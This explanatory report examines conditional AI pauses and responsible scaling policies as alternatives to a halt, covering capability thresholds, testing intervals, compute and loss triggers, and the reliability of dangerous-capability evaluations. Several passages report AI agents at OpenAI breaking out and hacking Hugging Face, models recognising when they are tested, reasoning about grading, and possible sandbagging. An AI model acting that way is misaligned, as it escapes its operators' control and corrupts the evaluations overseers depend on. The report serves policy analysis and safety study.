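# Objections to conditional AI pauses and responsible scaling policies as substitutes for a halt

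## What a conditional pause is and how it differs from a halt

A conditional pause is a commitment or rule to stop developing more capable artificial intelligence if tests reveal a specified dangerous ability before specified safeguards are in place. Until then, work continues. A halt stops that development now, whatever the latest tests show, and keeps it stopped until somebody finds grounds to restart it. Both proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which a small number of companies train. Both grew out of the worry that such systems could help people kill on a large scale or could escape human control.

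Most conditional pauses so far are company policies. Anthropic published the first, which it calls a responsible scaling policy (RSP). OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

### Origins in 2023

The public argument about stopping became prominent with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following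 them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a short halt. Its limit, set at GPT-4, applied at once, whether or not anyone had found a dangerous ability. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a week later, clarifies that the letter did not ask for a stop to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, but developers had continued training.

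The alternative came six months later in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post of September 2023. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and at the time it went by the name ARC Evals. An RSP, in its account, specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protective measures, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous until those measures improve. METR wanted a good policy to cover five things:

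- limits: which observations would indicate that it is unsafe to continue
- protections: which measures the developer needs in order to contain the risk
- evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs
- response: whether it is prepared to pause if protections cannot catch up
- accountability: how outsiders can tell whether it is keeping its word, and how it may change the policy

Anthropic's first RSP had taken effect a week before that post, on 19 September, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Other developers followed, many of them after a May 2024 summit in Seoul where sixteen companies agreed to publish similar frameworks. Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic that had adopted such frameworks by early 2026 in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

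Not every framework contains a conditional pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published policies and lists nine that set conditions for halting deployment and eight that set them for halting development. That count is now too high, because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it rewrote its RSP in February 2026.

### From threshold to pause

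When it announced that rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described the original principle as one of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". The fullest written example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force from May 2025 until the rewrite. The policy's approach to biological weapons shows how it was meant to work.

The developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards or a stop. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reasoning, which METR had set out in 2023, is that a person with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous pathogen. Such expertise is scarce, and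 a model that walked novices through the protocols would make it less scarce. METR quotes a similar threshold from OpenAI, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, relative to the tools available in 2021.

The next step is the capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. Anthropic first ran a quick check to decide whether a model needed the full evaluation. It did if it was "notably more capable" than the last model fully evaluated, which meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated refinements. In the full evaluation, staff had to map the likely routes to harm, test for the skills those routes require, and forecast how far scores might rise before the next round. They also had to try to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could. This meant testing versions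 without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, since an attacker might steal the model or find a way around the refusals.

At this stage, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had done so. So a conditional pause can be quite cautious, but only within the categories that somebody has thought to name.

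The developer then compares its safeguards with the required standard. Anthropic groups safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the weapons threshold called for ASL-3. To deploy a model under ASL-3, the company had to show that people trying to misuse it would be highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from it consistently. ASL-3 also required security, mainly against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without restrictions. That security had to hold against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not against a state programme aimed specifically at Anthropic.

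If the safeguards fell short, managers could first approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. Failing that, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model of comparable or greater capability until the security standard was met.

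A footnote narrows this last commitment. A company that met the security standard could keep training stronger models without meeting the deployment standard, as long as it did not release them. METR had made much the same distinction in its bioweapons example. There, a developer that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally, and one that cannot secure the weights must not develop further models with that capability.

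In a conditional pause, work resumes once the safeguards are sufficient. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, made that judgement and shared it with the board before going ahead. METR acknowledged that reaching this point might take a long time. It suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause for an AI able to cause human extinction or automate AI research.

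Anthropic put the weapons threshold into practice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold and applied ASL-3 as a precaution. The measures included classifiers, separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related material, and a bounty for outsiders who found ways around them. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which work because a large model takes a long time to copy. Because the safeguards were ready, the release went ahead without a pause. Defenders can fairly say that the policy worked as designed, but the release did not test the commitment to stop.

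Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the ASL-3 protections and a similar novice threshold, which now covers only chemical and biological weapons. But it no longer includes the earlier commitment to pause. Outside a few listed scenarios, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

A company can pause a release and still continue development, so a release delay is not a halt as defined above. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the decision as a pause in general release.

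### Why pessimists want a halt

The people who want a halt, here called pessimists, hold that no current method of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend) makes very powerful AI acceptably safe. The best-known organization that holds this view is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California. MIRI (2026) argues that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that its governance team compared four courses the world might take and found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, which is to build the means to monitor and restrict AI development and then probably use them for a long-term halt. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026),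 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, point to the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and hacked other companies. Outside MIRI, Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, pleads with developers to stop because nobody knows how to align these models reliably, and because people who lose control of one may never regain it. On these premises, waiting for a model to fail a test is a poor plan, since the first unmistakable failure might be one that nobody can correct.

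A halt need not be permanent. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Like a conditional pause, a halt of this kind has conditions, but they determine when development can resume.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the pessimists' premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because safe development seems possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He instead wants pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Much of the disagreement is about whether present methods, improved along the way,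 can be good enough, and how anyone would find out in time if they were not.

### Substitute, step or complement

People who support conditional pauses often mean different things. Some think a conditional pause can replace a halt. Others see it as a step towards a halt, or at least towards binding rules. People campaigning for a halt may also want companies to test their models and guard the weights in the meantime, which makes the conditional pause a complement. An objection that refutes one of these claims may not affect another.

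Readers worried that METR's post seemed to offer conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, "if it could be achieved globally and reliably". METR edited the post in October 2023 to disown that claim. The proviso leaves room for a weaker claim, that a halt would be better but is unachievable, so a conditional pause has to take its place. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the company's RSP, have both defended conditional pauses on grounds of what is achievable. Amodei takes the stronger position that a halt would be undesirable even if governments could arrange one.

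The technical objections target the substitute claim. A conditional pause will not stop what a halt would have stopped if thresholds trigger too late, tests miss what a model can do, or a developer accepts safeguards that would not hold. But if the pessimists are right that no safeguard is adequate for very powerful AI, a developer that applied its policy honestly would pause at the relevant threshold and never resume, so a perfectly executed conditional pause would become a halt. The disagreement is therefore largely about execution, including whether a company will keep its promise when doing so becomes expensive. The weaker version of the claim can still hold despite some of these objections, because a pause that fails to stop some dangerous development may still be better than no pause. That version fails if a halt turns out to be attainable, or if the pause stops so little that it hardly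 matters.

The step claim has the clearest support in the founding documents. METR called RSPs a first step, expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and hoped that companies' experience would give governments practice for tougher rules. Anthropic hoped that a model reaching a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In 2026, Anthropic reported that this had partly happened. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on such policies when they began to require developers to publish safety frameworks. But a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a duty to stop, and the thresholds did little to create agreement about risk, because the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. The objection to the tests is therefore also an objection to the step claim, since an ambiguous result gives a government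 little reason to act. Revisable promises weaken the step claim too, because a commitment that a company withdraws before it becomes hard to keep is weak evidence that stricter ones will follow.

The complement claim is the most modest of the claims and the hardest to refute. Filters against weapons-related requests and controls against theft are worth having whether or not a halt ever comes, even if the trigger for a pause is late or unreliable. The strongest objection is political. If officials and the public conclude from published policies that the risks are under control, a halt could become less likely, and the resulting harm might outweigh whatever the safeguards prevent. If this objection is right, it also defeats the step claim. A pessimist can therefore accept every technical criticism of RSPs and still be glad that companies have them, provided the political objection is wrong.

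This report examines each part of a conditional pause separately: the trigger, the tests, the safeguards and the promise. It then covers the pauses and slowdowns that companies have carried out, the political effect of conditional commitments, the defence that nothing stricter can win agreement, and the alternative of stopping first and setting conditions for the restart.

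## The trigger: whether capability thresholds fire too late

A capability threshold is useful only if the developer has time to act after learning that a model is nearing it. That depends on what the threshold describes, how often the developer tests, how long it takes to respond, and how fast models improve. Critics of conditional pauses doubt that developers will have enough time, especially now that AI does part of the research.

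### How developers write the thresholds

Most thresholds describe a dangerous ability that a model already has. In addition to its novice threshold for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic has one for new weapons, which applies to systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back such work. A well-funded team could use such a system instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists.

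OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger. In biology, High resembles Anthropic's novice threshold. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. A High model needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

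Thresholds for automated AI research also depend on speed. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain in a year.

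OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is higher. A superhuman research agent would meet it. So would an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI calls this second criterion a lagging indicator. If the company relied on it alone, three months at that pace would bring fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before the threshold was met.

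In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it will not treat its threshold as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. It reasons that the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may well stay steady. This is defensible, but it allows AI to take over a large part of the research before the threshold is crossed. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

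### How often developers test

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a full round of tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months of accumulated refinements. It also kept a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold. In October 2024 the company lengthened the three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly. It also dropped the fixed buffer, saying that the science of evaluation was not yet advanced enough to determine how wide one should be.

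Anthropic's current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. OpenAI's framework calls for tests during development and before deployment.

One advantage of measuring the interval between tests in effective compute rather than calendar time is that it shortens when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months and a sixfold rise nearly ten. That leaves a little over two months to run the tests and act on the results. If progress doubles in speed, the tests happen twice as often, but the time to run and act on them shrinks to about one month, and people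 may not react any faster.

### A buffer calculation

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from any company's policy. Suppose a developer designs its tests to raise the alarm when a model is still B months of normal progress away from a dangerous ability. In the worst case, a model only just avoids setting off the alarm, and the next tests are T months away. Running those tests and acting on the results takes another L months. If progress runs at s times its normal speed, models advance by s × (T + L) months' worth before the developer stops. The buffer is therefore wide enough only if

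B ≥ s × (T + L)

If the developer has a six-month buffer, tests every three months and takes one month to respond, it needs four months of buffer at the normal rate of progress and has two to spare. If progress is twice as fast, it needs eight months, and the buffer is too short. Models then reach the dangerous ability just as the next tests begin, and work continues for another month while the developer responds.

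| Speed of progress (s) | Buffer needed with tests every three months | Buffer needed with monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 2 months |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 20 months | 10 months |

More frequent testing helps a great deal, but even with continuous testing the developer would need a buffer of s × L. The formula can also understate the buffer, because it assumes that progress is smooth and that s stays constant between tests, but a new model can be months ahead of the last one.

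L depends on what the developer does when the alarm goes off. If it stops work, L covers only the time needed to test, decide and shut things down. If it keeps training while it builds the safeguards, L also includes the time needed to build them. OpenAI's experience with its Astra model gives some idea of the difference. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, reported that after a few days of evaluations the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was already pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to secure systems. OpenAI could stop work within days, but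 the safeguards took weeks, so a policy that stops work needs a much smaller buffer.

Even so, the warning came in time for the model's release but not for its development. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. The model had therefore probably already reached the threshold when the first warning came, and OpenAI had done some of its internal work on the model under controls that it then judged too weak.

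### How much progress has sped up

Nobody has a good estimate of s, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs. The news report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* gives one such figure for Anthropic. If Claude finished its quarter instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, s would be only about 1.3. But Claude may also speed up the work that people lead, so s could be higher. Anthropic's policy also points out that faster work does not translate directly into faster progress.

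A much higher number comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed figures for 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. With s at 7, the developer in the example would need a buffer of 28 months. But loss doesn't measure capability directly. METR's range for the acceleration was four to ten times, and capability scores showed no comparable jump, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

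The capability scores suggest something closer to 2. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people credit the second jump to AI help with research. Nostalgebraist doubts this because nobody explained the first jump that way, and suspects that Anthropic adopted the same training method later.

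If nostalgebraist is right, s may settle at its new level, but if AI-driven research is the cause, s could keep rising. The cause also matters for Anthropic's research threshold, which requires a plausible link to automation. But whatever doubled the speed, a developer that set a six-month buffer at the old pace now has three months of warning. If it notices the change, it can restore the margin by measuring again.

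Anthropic's research threshold corresponds to s = 2, and OpenAI's lagging indicator to s = 5. Either might not fire until a six-month buffer for weapons or cyberattacks is already too small.

### Westover's braking argument

Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the most general form of the timing objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). Westover criticises plans under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it cannot. Westover also doubts that anyone could judge a company's safety arguments well, but the timing objection holds even if they could. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may work more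 slowly than expected.

The comparison closely matches the buffer formula. The car's speed is s, its stopping time is L, and B is the distance from the edge at which the driver brakes. Read this way, the argument rules out only late thresholds. A driver who brakes far enough from the edge is safe. Uncertainty about the brakes is a reason to brake earlier, but it does not follow that the driver should brake immediately, however far away the edge is.

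The braking argument supports a halt now if stopping would take longer than the time left before AI gains its first catastrophic ability. A properly placed threshold would then already have fired, and defenders of conditional pauses should agree to stop. The dispute therefore depends on how near the danger is. Westover thinks that the security failures and the OpenAI incident of 2026 already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. Someone who believes that the first catastrophic ability is still years away can accept the braking argument and support continuing development for now.

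Westover's other two timing arguments are harder to answer by moving the threshold. One concerns theft. A capability threshold protects a dangerous model, but the methods for building one may be worth stealing before any such model exists. Westover points to an October 2026 report that researchers from a cybersecurity start-up had got inside Anthropic. A pause can also add to what a thief could take. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if companies stop building stronger models but keep inventing better methods, the unused methods pile up. Others could steal them, or the company could use them to catch up very quickly once it resumed. In the formula, s might therefore be highest just after a pause.

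Developers could address this by requiring strong security earlier, whatever their models can do. A halt would not protect existing secrets either, although one that also covered research would keep developers from creating more. Westover concedes that weak security does not clearly justify pausing now, since somewhat better models might help companies secure their systems.

The other argument is about coordination. Governments and rival companies have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, but they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now. If the trigger for a conditional pause fires without warning, there may be too little time to negotiate an international agreement. An early trigger would leave more time, but it wouldn't demonstrate the company's good faith until it fired. A halt therefore has an advantage, though only if others respond to the example.

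### Use inside the company

Some triggers apply only when a company releases a model, by which time its staff may have been using it for months. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model rated High in biology needs strong security during development but needs safeguards against misuse only before external release. Anthropic's charts from December 2026 included three models, from August, September and November, that it had not released. The newest scored well above Anthropic's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心.

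In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and Astra was not involved, so a pause triggered at Critical could not have prevented the break-in. But the trigger was not the only problem. OpenAI had already rated earlier models High for cyberattack capability, and that level required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use.

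Westover adds that rules tied to deployment give companies a reason to keep strong models in-house, where outsiders learn less about them. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for reporting on risky internal models helps, but if progress is running at double speed, those 30 days contain two months of normal progress. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more direct remedy proposed by Amodei, in which companies would wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. This delay would also hold down s, because the newest models would not immediately help build their successors.

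### Triggers based on compute and loss

Testing every model is expensive, so regulators often look for a simpler sign that a model deserves attention. They usually use the amount of computation used to train it, and a common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. That threshold now misses many of the models it was meant to catch. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less computation than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to better algorithms.

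Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that a rule based only on 10²⁶ operations would miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A lower threshold only delays the problem. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years.

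The disclosure does not show that all of the strongest models took little compute to train. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Still, as algorithms improve, a fixed compute trigger fires at higher and higher levels of capability, and may not fire at all. Effective compute corrects for this, but outsiders cannot calculate it without knowing the company's methods. The problem also affects a halt, because many proposed international agreements rely on monitoring compute, as backslashN notes.

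Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss can be measured before the later stages of training, so it could give early warning, and Kaplan agrees that it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a model with lower loss isn't always more capable after later training. Faisal reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have stopped it and allowed the more capable o3. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on loss might never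 be reached.

Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure would be particularly useful for timing, since a developer could test more often as the speed-up grows.

### Earlier triggers and what they cost

A wider buffer could in principle answer the timing objection, but somebody has to choose the width, and Anthropic gave up its fixed buffer because it could not justify one. The choice may depend on how likely a model is to cross the threshold before the next check. Suppose staff put that chance at 10% for the next fourfold increase in effective compute. They must then weigh a 90% chance of holding back a harmless model if they stop against a 10% chance of breaching the threshold if they continue. A policy that names only the threshold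 does not settle which risk to take.

Forecasts might narrow the uncertainty. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tests six ways of predicting how well AI agents will perform by checking them against past results. Some methods predict benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability. Such forecasts can give a developer months more warning than a test would. But a forecast based on release dates assumes that the past pace will continue, so it is least reliable when that pace is changing.

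An early-warning threshold avoids some of this guesswork because the developer can observe when it is reached. OpenAI uses its High level for self-improvement in this way, as the point by which it should have made much of the safety investment it will need at Critical. The gap between the levels is then the buffer. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, Zvi Mowshowitz worried that High was set too high for cyberattacks and that Critical might soon follow. On 23 January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the company to reach High in cybersecurity "soon", according to CISO Marketplace's *OpenAI Signals Imminent Cybersecurity High Threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex Transforms Defensive Security* (2026). By 7 August OpenAI could not rule out Critical, so the warning period was less than seven months. That might have been enough, since the developer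 in the worked example needs only four months to test and respond, but OpenAI was still strengthening its safeguards when the period ended.

Earlier triggers also produce more false alarms. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, if a model showed a certain ability to replicate itself and operate autonomously. In 2024 the company decided that this level of ability did not call for ASL-3, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. If a model had reached the original threshold before then, the company would have had to add safeguards that it later judged unwarranted, or stop until they were in place.

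A wide buffer can also lengthen a pause, because work stops sooner but the safeguards may not be ready any sooner. Westover wants AI development to slow down immediately, but still lists pausing for too long as a possible downside, since an adversary might build powerful AI first. Westover estimates that the US leads China by several months, and a pause by American companies alone could use up that lead unless China paused too. Pessimists consider a few months lost on a harmless model trivial compared with the chance of extinction. Amodei and others who expect large benefits from AI, or fear that an authoritarian state would take the lead, have more reason to put the trigger close to the danger, even though that leaves the least room to stop if there is a mistake about s.

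## The tests: whether evaluations can show that a threshold has been crossed

A developer can act only on the dangers that its tests reveal, however early it sets a threshold. Pessimists distrust the tests because a model's failure at a task is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success, and a policy that lets work continue after a failure relies on that weaker evidence. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it has the skill to do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have worded the task badly, given it poor tools or stopped too soon.

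Nobody can responsibly run a full test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, so testers measure components of that ability, such as knowledge of virology. A model that really lacks a necessary component cannot help an attacker much, so a low score can be reassuring. A high score proves less, because an attacker would need many other things. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker looking for better tests to fund, warned that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play" in conditional commitments. It wanted tests on which a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

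Without such tests, a developer can end up with results that do not prove a model either safe or dangerous, whether it passes or fails. Anthropic was in that position in 2025.

### How tests go wrong

In AI testing, elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI helps novices solve eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The 57 participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. But the models often did better still when they worked alone, so a developer that judged them by the novices' results would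 have underestimated them.

Test results also depend on how evaluators score refusals. In one problem set, Zhang and colleagues gave a model zero when it refused to answer. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology tests, which gives a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it complied.

Tests before release also miss improvements that come afterwards. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), points out that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Such tools would improve the model's practical abilities without changing its weights.

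Other tests become too easy. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, Claude went from below leading experts to comfortably above them within a year, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Righetti notes that companies could once help rule out serious risk by showing that their models did worse than experts. Most biology benchmarks no longer support that argument. Replacing them is expensive. He puts the cost of LAB-Bench, another set of biology problems, at $2.9 million, and models tend to beat such tests within months.

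Models have also become good at recognising tests. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when people were testing it. In 2026 Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of its samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast.

OpenAI has been fairly frank about the limits of its tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, it added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on test awareness. OpenAI also tracks what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. This measure misses any such reasoning that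 the model does not write down, and Forkast reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to read than its predecessor's.

A model's ability to detect that it is being tested undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of skill. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, that is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. In a test of skill, detection matters only if the model then does worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

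Sandbagging is hard to rule out without circular reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model at the time, could not have undermined the assessment of its alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. But Anthropic knows about that unreliability mainly from observing and testing the model, and a model that was holding back would distort those observations. The company considered this possibility and concluded that the model's deception abilities did not "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". It also cited the model's continuity with earlier ones. That makes the argument less circular, because weaker predecessors were less able to deceive anyone, but it helps less when a new model is much more capable than the last.

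There is much stronger evidence that frontier models recognise tests than that they deliberately fail tests of dangerous capabilities. Pessimists can fairly reply that a model that did so successfully would leave little evidence. For now, ordinary testing errors are enough to make a test inconclusive, as Anthropic found when testing for capabilities related to biological weapons.

### The ASL-3 case

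Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under ASL-2, its baseline safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company then applied stronger safeguards, ASL-3, to one model. Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be sufficiently far below the novice weapons threshold, but the model had improved on some related tasks. The company therefore decided in advance to release its next leading model under ASL-3, even if it had not established that the model needed it. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on several tests, including tasks related to acquiring a virus, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from anything they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less and stayed under ASL-2.

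Much of this evidence came from written exercises. In one set of trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to the plans written with Claude Opus 4 and found substantially fewer critical failures in them.

Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight participants and basic procedures, and found no sign that Claude helped. The result was not entirely reassuring, though, because everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. A lack of hands-on skill might therefore protect the public less than many experts had assumed.

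A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous material, and limited the other 76 to the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked independently in a laboratory on tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given only broad goals and had to choose the methods and materials themselves. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

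The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Hardly anybody did.

| Success rate | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, as experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
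| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

In the core result, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is wide, from about a quarter to 2.6. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

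Other measures favoured AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the uncertainty range again included no effect. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI seems to have helped modestly, mostly with getting started and making progress.

Weak elicitation may have hidden a larger effect. Although models can help diagnose problems from photographs, 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But part of the problem was the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so a few more hours of practice might not have changed much.

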